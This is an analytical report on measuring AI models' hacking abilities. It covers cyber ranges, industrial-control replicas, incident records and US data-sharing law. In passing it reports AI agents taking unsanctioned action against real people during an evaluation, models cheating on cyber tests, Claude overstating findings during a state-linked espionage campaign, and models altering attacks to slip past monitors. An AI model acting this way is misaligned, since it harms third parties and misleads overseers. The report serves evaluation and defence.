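Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time, so the wait should have been somewhat shorter. Even so, by May 2026 Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. It was limited to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per task. AISI keeps the limit low partly because success rates without it are too high for the calculation to work.

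### From puzzles to networks

AISI often gets only a short time with a model before release, so from 2023 it wanted tests that could be scored automatically. It started with capture-the-flag tasks rather than the question-and-answer sets common at the time. Ghanem says that AISI commissioned its own tasks before adapting public ones, because it thought it understood the risks better than competition organisers did. Nobody had attempted the new tasks, so AISI had to pay for its own human baselines. By 2026 it had timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

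New tasks also tended to resemble old ones. Nearly all ran on Linux servers, although an attacker in a company's offices would encounter Windows machines. The simulated network was usually a handful of machines that could all connect to each other, whereas a real company separates its network into layers. The tasks had few convincing false trails and little of the long, dull exploration that real attacks require, because competition players would not enjoy it. Ghanem wants to measure this exploration because models and people may differ most there.

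Good defensive monitoring was especially rare. Ghanem says the first thing to check when assessing this kind of risk is probably whether a model can avoid being caught. Finding a flag is also weak evidence that an attacker could remove data or disrupt a service afterwards.

Instead of patching these gaps one at a time, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines on which people can practise or test attacks. AISI's ranges consist of virtual machines running on large physical servers, so its engineers can install any operating system and connect the machines however they like. The difficult part is making the whole network coherent. In a real company, a document on one machine may explain how another part of the network works. Tools that assemble ranges automatically tend to lose these links, so a person has to plan the network as a whole.

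Cyber ranges existed long before language models, but AISI could not find any that met its needs. The biggest market for ranges is training security staff, and those ranges usually teach one weakness at a time and offer few wrong paths to take. Others date from the early 2020s and suit much simpler AI systems. Ghanem says good ranges are scarce mainly because the people who could build them are "busy defending the actual systems", and thinks that is probably what they should be doing.

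Companies also struggle to maintain accurate copies of their own networks, because updating a copy takes engineers away from securing the real network. Good copies are therefore rare, and a company that wanted to help an evaluator might have no up-to-date copy to lend, even if its lawyers agreed.

### The Last Ones

AISI bought the skill it lacked from SpecterOps, a security company. The company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes AISI thanking it for designing and building the ranges in AISI's main study of long attacks. A security firm cannot pass on a client's network plan, but its staff can build a fictional network with the kinds of weakness they keep meeting, much as virologists wrote questions about problems from their own laboratories. SpecterOps now offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds others to order, so an evaluator with enough money can buy a fair amount of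 realism without access to any company's files.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI ran them on two ranges, a small industrial one and a corporate network called "The Last Ones". The corporate network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack consists of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Counting steps gives a model partial credit for an unfinished attack, which an ordinary flag does not.

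Each attempt starts with the model already inside the network and so leaves out the break-in, which often begins with a deceptive email. AISI's cyber team had stopped prioritising such emails because, Ghanem says, the evidence on that risk was already good.

The results improved with newer models and with more computing. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained that much, its average would be:

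9.8 × 1.59 ≈ 15.6 steps

AISI later reported an average of 16 for Opus 4.6 at the larger budget, which is consistent with the earlier result. The improvement came from paying for more tokens and required no skill from the person running the model. An evaluator with a small budget would therefore have underestimated the danger, however realistic the network was.

The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or only 43% of the work, so the later steps are evidently longer. Estimates of human effort are rough, and in later posts AISI put the full attack at about 20 hours.

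In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By July four publicly released models had done it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10, but Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, after which it could not withdraw it.

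Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. Between 3 successes and 6, the difference is 0.3, and its standard error is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.21

The gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. This evidence alone does not rule out the sceptics' view that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview.

More attempts would add little cost, since AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, which comes to about $850 for ten runs. Building the network and keeping it safe cost far more. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026 it described changes it had made to secure its tests. AISI had also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone needs to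 check how a model reached a high score before relying on that score.

### Zero Energy

"The Last Ones" was an easy target in some ways. Its designers had planted a route through it, it had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore designed harder networks, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. Few evaluators outside government could get advice from a body like the NCSC.

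In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months before GPT-6 Astra, had never solved it. AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The range had taken five months of work, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

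GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. A model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing that, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. So the model is reliable on this network, although a dozen runs on one network are much weaker evidence of how it would do on others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to the public version.

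The result is still strong evidence of a jump in ability, because the models found routes that AISI had not put there. But Zero Energy was useful for measuring ability for only a very short time. Models went from no successes to complete success on it within one generation, and it cannot now be used to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some privately held tests still contain tasks that the models tested have not solved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports results on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, but neither solved any in the "Elite" category. This suggests that a test can stay useful for longer if its makers include tasks well beyond current models' abilities, but outsiders have to trust Irregular about what those tasks contain.

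### An open alternative

Only AISI and its partners can run AISI's ranges, but in June 2026 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a set of networks that anyone can download. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, along with eight simulated company networks. The flaws test whether a model can find and use a way in from outside, a step that "The Last Ones" skips, and the networks test what it can do once inside.

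| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1 | 8, plus 15 web applications |
| Machines | About 20 | 156 |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Outside for the applications, an entry point for the networks |
| Defences | None active | Antivirus, decoys or monitoring in some networks |
| Availability | AISI and partners | Public |
| GPT-5.5's result | 3 of 10 complete attacks | 16.1% of application tasks, 31.7% of network tasks |

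Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, and GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex did best on both parts. The table's two results for GPT-5.5 use different scales, since one counts complete attacks along a single planned route and the other averages many separate tasks over three runs. The eight networks average about 20 machines each, similar in size to AISI's, while a large company has thousands.

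The Fudan team also varied how much the model knew at the start. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled on the applications, from 16.1% to 33.0%, but rose by less than half on the networks, from 31.7% to 46.3%. Finding the weak spot was apparently a larger part of the difficulty when attacking an application from outside than when working inside a network. An evaluator who includes the flaw's location in the test data therefore removes much of the work.

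Everything in AgentCyberRange is open to download, so no company had to give up a confidential network plan for it. The team also included some flaws that were not yet public, and the AI systems found others the team had not known about, including one in the popular image-generation program ComfyUI. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a university group can build realistic tests from public software and its own research.

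Other researchers can check the tasks and repeat the results, which they cannot do with "The Last Ones". But publication exposes the benchmark to contamination, and the previously undisclosed flaws lose their advantage once a model's training data includes them. The best scores in June left plenty of room for improvement, but they predate GPT-6 Astra.

### The missing defenders

Public software can replace much of the private data on flaws, and experienced designers can invent a plausible network, but data on defenders is harder to replace. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find and build working exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. How well a target is defended depends partly on whether anyone notices the attack and stops it.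 To judge GPT-6 Astra, which met the threshold, OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with experts' assessments.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes a 32-step attack 70% of the time when nobody is watching. Suppose also that each step has the same independent chance, p, of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. The model's chance of success is:

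0.7 × (1 − p)³²

The model succeeds about 51% of the time if p is 1%, but about 2% of the time if p is 10%. The same model could therefore be a serious threat or a minor one, and testing it on a range without defenders cannot show which.

In real attacks, however, some steps are much easier to detect than others, and a capable model can learn to avoid them. Liu and colleagues tried to account for this by adding decoy machines, antivirus software and, in some cases, a monitor that reacts to suspicious behaviour. The AI systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past the defences, but they also triggered decoys and left warning signs. These defences are still the researchers' own approximation, and they do not establish how often a tired analyst with hundreds of alerts would act on the right one. Monitoring firms could estimate that from their clients' alert records, which would give evaluators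 a measured value of p instead of a guess.

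## Power, water and industrial plant: data held by operators

A hacking test on an office network affects only computers, even if it includes realistic defenders. At a power station or waterworks, computers also control machinery such as pumps, turbines and valves. The computers and controllers that run this machinery make up an industrial control system. Security firms call this operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from a company's ordinary IT.

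Evaluators can't safely test a model's attacks on a working plant. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. Evaluators therefore need a replica, but much of the information required to build an accurate one never leaves the plant.

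### What the replica has to include

The basic device is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a short program and adjusts valves and motors many times a second. Engineers write that program for one plant. A number in the controller's memory might be a tank level or a pump speed, and it can be hard to tell which without the plant's documents. With a generic program, an evaluator can test whether a model reaches the controller, but not whether it could identify what to change. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that this need for specialist knowledge has long discouraged hackers from attacking such systems, though the experts interviewed think AI is lowering the barrier.

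Plant layouts show how the machines connect and which have backups. Shutting down one pump has little effect if a second starts automatically. Sensor histories record normal readings for conditions such as a winter night or a summer peak, and those readings determine whether an operator would notice a change.

The replica also needs a physical process, real or simulated, that responds to the controllers. For a simple tank with straight sides, the water level follows:

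rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) ÷ surface area

In an invented example, a tank has a surface of 20 square metres, and an attacker makes inflow exceed outflow by 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The level rises 2.5 centimetres a minute, so a tank with one metre to spare overflows after 40 minutes. In that time an alarm may sound, an operator may close a valve by hand, or a separate safety system may stop the pump. A test that ends when the model sends the command would record a successful attack, even though the real result might be a short shutdown. Evaluators therefore need to know how the safety system behaves, which operators have good reason to keep secret.

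This takes a lot of equipment. For an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, built an environment with nearly 70 physical control devices and workstations, plus 100 virtual machines.

### Who has the data

Utilities and factory owners have the most complete records of their own sites, including controller programs, drawings and sensor histories. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, warned Congress that AI hacking particularly threatens small, under-resourced operators in sectors such as water and energy. These operators may also be the least able to help with AI testing, because one that struggles to pay for security is unlikely to have engineers free to prepare the data.

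Equipment makers know about their products' faults across many customers. Evaluators can buy a controller, but it comes without the plant-specific program, which the operator or a contractor writes later.

Industrial security firms monitor many plants and can compare them, and some also investigate attacks. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility by someone using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. These firms increasingly work with AI developers, but so far mostly on defence. Nozomi Networks, for example, joined an Anthropic programme in October 2026 to help operators use AI safely.

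US national laboratories have built physical testbeds that they can use without an operator's permission. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has a cyber range that combines computer and physical data from energy systems. NLR also studies how attackers might use AI models against industrial equipment.

A few universities offer cheaper options. *GATE*, a poster from Purdue University, describes a simulated power plant and water-treatment plant that run on Amazon's cloud service, so researchers don't have to buy physical equipment such as pumps. The Singapore University of Technology and Design runs a small working water-treatment plant and shares recordings from it, including some of staged attacks, with researchers who ask. Engineers at a company, Eastman Chemical, also published a simulation of a real chemical process in 1993. They altered the details to protect trade secrets, and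 researchers have used the simulation ever since.

### US legal protection

Two US schemes protect sensitive infrastructure data that the government holds. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) runs one for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). CEII covers detailed engineering, design or vulnerability information about energy systems that could help someone plan an attack, but not a facility's general location. Congress exempted this information from public-records requests in 2015, and FERC rewrote its rules in 2016.

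The other scheme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), protects data that companies give the government voluntarily. It dates from the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. A company has to ask for protection when it submits the data. After that, the public cannot obtain the government's copy through records requests, regulators cannot use it against the company, and opponents in a civil lawsuit cannot use it directly.

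| | CEII | PCII |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Energy | All critical infrastructure, including water |
| Who may see it | Officials, and outsiders who show a need and sign a non-disclosure agreement | Trained officials and government contractors who need it for infrastructure security |
| Nonprofit, university or AI developer | Can apply | Only as a government contractor |
| CAISI | Can apply | Plausibly, if the test serves infrastructure security |

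Both schemes predate frontier models, so how officials would treat an AI evaluator is partly a guess. CEII looks like the easier route. An applicant has to explain what the information is for, why other sources won't do, and how long it will be needed. FERC then weighs that need against the sensitivity of the data.

The non-disclosure agreement is a bigger problem for an AI test because it lets the recipient use the data only for the stated purpose and discuss it only with other authorised people. The developer or cloud company that runs the model would receive any protected grid diagram included in a prompt, so it would probably also need authorisation, unless the evaluator could run the model on its own machines.

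FERC also lacks much of the data needed for a test. It holds planning models of the transmission grid and engineering reports on dams, which could help evaluators test whether an AI model can choose targets. But it is much less likely to have controller programs or sensor histories, and it does not regulate municipal waterworks.

PCII may include better material, but CISA can share it only for purposes connected with infrastructure security. A national laboratory working for CISA would easily qualify. The British AISI has no obvious way to qualify, since the scheme is designed for US officials and their contractors.

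Neither scheme stops an operator from giving an evaluator its own files under a private contract. Mandatory reliability standards do require power companies to control who sees information about their most important control systems. But for most operators the bigger obstacle is that they would take on a risk and get little in return. Legal uncertainty adds to their reluctance. Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies volunteer, including when the public might see it.

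### Cooling Tower

AISI's main published test of attacks on industrial systems uses a simulated network called "Cooling Tower", the smaller of the two ranges in its study of long attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's study, the best models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

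The version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed the corporate range in April 2026 could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result also combines two skills:

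chance of completing the range = chance of getting through the IT × chance of then completing the industrial part

Suppose, for illustration, that the model succeeded in 30% of runs overall and got through the IT systems in half of them. Its success rate on the industrial part would then be 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If it always got through the IT systems, that rate would be 30%. The overall score is therefore a lower limit on the model's success rate on the industrial part. An evaluator could measure that rate directly by starting some runs at the controllers.

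There is little newer evidence. In July AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It said results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with those on the corporate network, but gave no Cooling Tower scores. Zero Energy, the harder range that two OpenAI models solved later in the year, is not an industrial test despite its name. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as representing a company doing sensitive commercial research, where the goal is to take over the Windows systems in the research section. GPT-6 Astra's success there suggests that the IT sections of Cooling Tower would no longer stop the best models, but it is not evidence that they can handle controllers.

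### Claude and the model waterworks

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, has facilities that an AI company would struggle to build. It runs scale models of a hydroelectric dam, a seaport, a freight railway, a wastewater plant and a drinking-water plant for CISA. PNNL says the drinking-water model has real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, and the kinds of controllers common in US plants. The model imitates some of the treatment, using air instead of ozone and LEDs instead of disinfecting ultraviolet lamps, but it can still reproduce real faults, such as an overflowing tank, badly treated water or operators losing track of what the plant is doing.

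In summer 2025 PNNL researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to run simulated attacks on this plant. In this exercise, called adversary emulation, defenders recreate a known attack to see whether their protections would stop it. The laboratory supplied the plant, the cyber expertise and a software agent called ALOHA, which connects Claude to tools that the researchers had partly written in advance. A user describes an attack in ordinary English, and ALOHA works out the steps and carries them out. When one of the prepared tools failed, Claude detected the failure and switched to another known technique, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

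The attack had more than 100 steps. Anthropic says reconstructing it took three hours, while PNNL says the three hours covered defending against it, which would be a larger job. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says reconstructing such an attack by hand would typically take weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The human figure is an estimate, because nobody timed a team of experts doing the same work. In a second comparison from the project, a person had needed 20 to 30 days to turn a leaked manual from the criminal group Conti into working techniques, and ALOHA needed about an hour. Those figures come from a researcher quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence staff. Even if both human figures are several times too high, ALOHA saves a lot of time.

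But the study is weak evidence of how much Claude would help an attacker. The researchers were experts, they gave Claude a description of the attack and some of the tools, and the purpose was defensive. The study shows how much time AI can save skilled people, not whether a novice could plan and carry out an attack. Neither organisation published a success rate, so the result is also hard to compare with Cooling Tower. Anthropic had already released stronger models by the time it described the work.

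The study is better evidence about how to get realistic test conditions. Anthropic wrote that "neither party could have done this kind of experimentation without the other". A developer with no plant data got a test on working equipment, and no utility had to release its drawings. PNNL notes that a company that has paid to reconstruct an attack has little incentive to share the details. A public laboratory can do that work once for several developers.

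### Would the results hold at another plant?

PNNL has one drinking-water model, but the United States has more than 153,000 public drinking-water systems. They range from small village supplies to big-city works, and their equipment varies in age and manufacturer. PNNL says an important next step is to try ALOHA on other types of system.

Success on a single replica is enough to show that a model can attack some plants of that kind. Failure is much less informative, because the model may have met an obstacle that other plants lack. Estimating how often a model would succeed across the whole sector is harder still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's average success rate over all plants is 50%, and that the rate at individual plants typically differs from this average by 25 percentage points. The typical error in an estimate of the average is then:

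√(0.25² ÷ plants + 0.1875 ÷ total runs)

The second term is the ordinary luck of individual runs.

| Test | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 10 runs at one plant | 29 points |
| 1,000 runs at one plant | 25 points |
| 1 run at each of 10 plants | 16 points |
| 10 runs at each of 10 plants | 9 points |

Building nine more replicas reduces the error far more than running the test 1,000 times on one replica, which barely helps. Data from several operators would therefore be more useful to an evaluator than very detailed data from one. The calculation assumes that the plants are a random sample, but evaluators use whichever plants they can build or borrow, so the true error could be larger.

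Some parts of an attack should transfer better than others. Attackers often reach the controllers through an office network, and office networks have much in common. Many plants also use the same popular makes of controller. The best evidence that models can adapt comes from *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on unfamiliar systems in its isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, found other approaches when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. This is a stronger result than PNNL's because the models had to work out the systems for themselves. But all eight scenarios took place in one laboratory, and Booz Allen sells security services.

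Knowledge of the last stage of an attack probably transfers least well from one plant to another. Making a piece of equipment move is much easier than causing lasting damage, which depends on the plant's layout, its safety systems and how quickly staff react. A model that has learned one plant's weak point may have to learn the next plant's from scratch.

Evaluators can cover more plants if they test only planning, because they then need descriptions instead of equipment. The security company Frenos gave 10 AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. Sabin reports that three of the models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, while three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans, or about 252 per model if Frenos divided them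 equally, so chance cannot explain such a wide gap. The models may have differed in skill or in how often they refused, but outsiders cannot tell which because Frenos did not name them. The plans were also not carried out against any plant, so some might have failed in practice.

In the Mexican case, the attacker used AI to identify the water company's industrial systems, but every attempt to get into them failed, according to SecurityWeek. One failure in early 2026 is little guide to what later models could do, but it happened on a working utility's network rather than one designed by an evaluator.

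The US government has begun building tests that deliberately vary the target. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for power and industrial systems developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users can change one element at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The department is inviting utilities, equipment suppliers and other laboratories to take part.

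Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed that the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) had announced three months earlier. Utilities and their suppliers upload the AI models they use to run or plan energy systems to Mjölnir, which checks how easily an attacker could manipulate those models. Taking part benefits a utility directly, unlike handing plant data to an AI evaluator. If Stormbreaker can offer a similar benefit, operators may be more willing to describe their real plants. Without those descriptions, Stormbreaker's designers have to guess which differences between plants matter.

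## Incident records and the schemes for sharing them

Evaluators would have to guess less about which obstacles matter if they had good records of past attacks. A full incident record describes how the attacker got in, what they tried next, which attempts failed, who noticed and what damage followed. Few records are that complete, and the organisations with the best ones rarely let evaluators see them.

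### What an evaluator would do with them

Incident records help evaluators choose realistic tasks. If most intrusions at water utilities begin with a stolen password, a test that begins with a rare software flaw measures the wrong skill. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, makes it easier to match tests to incidents because investigators and evaluators can use the same names for the same actions. But an entry in ATT&CK shows only that somebody has seen attackers use the technique, and gives little evidence of how often it works.

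Success rates matter because AI help makes the most difference where attackers usually fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ransomware attack has three steps. The attacker breaks into a company's network, takes over an administrator's account and then locks the files. The steps succeed 50%, 20% and 80% of the time, counting only attackers who completed the step before. The whole attack then succeeds 8% of the time:

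0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

If AI help lifts the middle step to 60%, the overall rate triples:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

Now suppose that the middle step already succeeded 90% of the time. The whole attack would work 36% of the time without AI, and perfect help with that step would raise this to only 40%, an increase of about a ninth. A model could get the same excellent score on a test of the middle step in both cases. To judge whether that score is alarming, the evaluator needs to know how well attackers already do without AI.

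Attackers can also try again. If they get five independent attempts at the middle step, each with a 20% chance, at least one works about two thirds of the time:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Raising the chance of success on each attempt to 60% now raises the chance of completing the step to about 99%, so the whole attack becomes only one and a half times as likely to succeed. If a record omits the number of attempts, readers can't tell this case from the one in which AI help tripled the danger.

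Suppose next that 1,000 attackers try, with one attempt at each step. About 500 fail to break in, 400 fail to take over the account and 20 fail to lock the files, which leaves 80 successes. The break-in accounts for the most failures, but taking over the account is much harder for those who reach that step. Incomplete records are even more misleading. If companies notice only the 100 attackers who reach the last step, the success rate in their records will be 80% instead of 8%.

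With the number of attempts, an evaluator can also turn a score into a rough estimate of harm. At 1,000 attempts a year, the rise from 8% to 24% means:

1,000 × (0.24 − 0.08) = 160 extra successful attacks a year

This assumes that AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged, which is probably wrong. Meserole told Congress that some poorly defended targets may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but that this will probably change as attacks become easier to automate. Attack counts from before capable AI models therefore probably underestimate future attempts.

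The same arithmetic is much less useful for biological attacks, because there have been so few. If attacks of a certain kind happened at random in a country, averaging one every ten years, there would still be about a 5% chance of recording none in 30 years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Individual cases can be more informative than the totals. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, repeatedly failed to cause mass casualties with biological agents in the early 1990s, and researchers later interviewed some of its members to find out why. An evaluator could use such a history to choose which skills to test, but not to calculate a success rate.

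### Who has the records

| Holder | What it records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | System logs, damage and costs | Attempts that nobody noticed |
| Incident-response firms | Reconstructed attacks on many clients | Attacks that failed early |
| Insurers | Claims and customers' stated security measures | The attacker's individual steps |
| Sector sharing centres | Members' warnings about current threats | The full course of an attack |
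| Government agencies | Reports, criminal cases and intelligence | Incidents that nobody reported |
| Laboratories | Accidents, exposures and near misses | Deliberate misuse |
| AI developers | Prompts, replies and the model's actions | What happened outside the model |

Victims have the original evidence, but sharing it puts them at more risk than anyone else. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing it. A company that expects to have to hand over such a report has reason to keep it short, or to ask investigators not to write one.

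Incident-response firms, which companies hire to investigate and stop attacks, can compare hundreds of cases. Some publish yearly statistics on how attackers got in and how long they went unnoticed. But clients usually call these firms after an attack has gone far enough to cause alarm, so their figures are biased in the same way as in the ransomware example. Insurers know what attacks cost, which helps an evaluator estimate damage, but small losses never become claims.

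Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which members warn each other. Members mostly want something they can act on the same day, such as an internet address to block, and have little use for a long account of an attacker's failures.

US government incident records are patchy. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form that describes attackers' actions in ATT&CK terms. The agency expects better data to help it link incidents that would otherwise look separate. Consistent descriptions would also let it count techniques across many cases, and evaluators would want those counts when choosing tasks. Companies that report voluntarily can get protection under PCII, the US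 scheme for infrastructure data, but the scheme also denies most outside evaluators access to the data.

Laboratory accident reports are the nearest biological equivalent. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees laboratories that work with especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, publishes yearly totals of losses and possible releases without naming the laboratories. Detailed reports could help evaluators identify procedures that go wrong even for trained staff. But laboratories report spills because they are dangerous, and have no reason to report a culture that failed to grow, even though a record of that failure may be more useful for testing whether AI could help a novice.

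### What AI developers see and what they publish

Only AI developers have full logs of how people misuse the models they host. A victim sees only the commands that reached its network, while the developer can also see what the attacker asked for, which replies were useless and how the attacker rephrased a request after a refusal. With enough cases, a developer could estimate how often individual steps of an attack succeed, counting attempts that never reached a victim.

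These logs have gaps too. A developer often can't tell whether an attack worked, and an attacker can move between several companies' models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine leaves no log with its developer. A developer can study only the misuse it recognises, so its case files leave out the attackers who hid their purpose best.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish reports on misuse they have found. These typically describe the suspected attacker, the kind of target, the techniques and the company's response, such as closing accounts. The public evidence is enough to show that the threat is real. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at several stages of attacks, from reconnaissance to data theft, and that less skilled criminals had sold AI-generated ransomware. But this account doesn't include how often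 the attackers succeeded at each stage.

In November 2025 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each campaign. It also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. This suggests that a realistic test should measure how much time attackers lose checking the model's claims.

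Anthropic was much less precise about results in its account, saying only that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. That could mean three, a success rate of 10%, or six, a rate of 20%. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released no technical indicators, such as addresses or files, that other organisations could look for in their own logs.

Developers have good reasons to leave out full transcripts, which could serve as instructions for other attackers, expose victims or interfere with a criminal investigation. These reasons apply much less to totals, such as how many accounts tried a certain kind of attack and how far they got. Developers may also want to avoid bad publicity, since a high total would suggest that their safeguards are weak.

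Outside investigators sometimes provide some of the missing information. The single reported failure at the Mexican water utility is more useful to an evaluator than many descriptions of techniques.

### The 2015 sharing law

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove the fear of lawsuits. The Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Sharing is voluntary. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that the Act offers confidentiality and protection from regulatory enforcement.

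The Act covers technical signs of a threat and ways to defend against it, but only when companies share them for a cybersecurity purpose. An evaluator could argue that testing a model's hacking skills is such a purpose. A cautious company lawyer might still refuse to approve the sharing, because Congress wrote the Act with network defenders in mind.

Legal protection did not guarantee that companies would share much. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated sharing system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the Act was in force throughout that period.

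The Act expired at the end of September 2025 and has since continued under short extensions. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), once during the 2025 government shutdown. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, is blocking it. Paul wants the bill to include a ban on officials pressuring social media companies over speech, which has little to do with sharing threat data. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that business groups are now trying to get a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill.

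The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing. Alliance members joined to share, though, so they are probably the companies least likely to stop. Daniel thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting. An evaluator who wants records from a utility or hospital that has never shared any would be asking that kind of organisation.

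Daniel favours renewing the Act for a medium term to give Congress time to update it for AI. Its current definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but Daniel would like them to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission.

### Compulsory reporting

Congress moved from encouraging incident reports to requiring them when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to concerns after major attacks, including the one on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. Covered organisations will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

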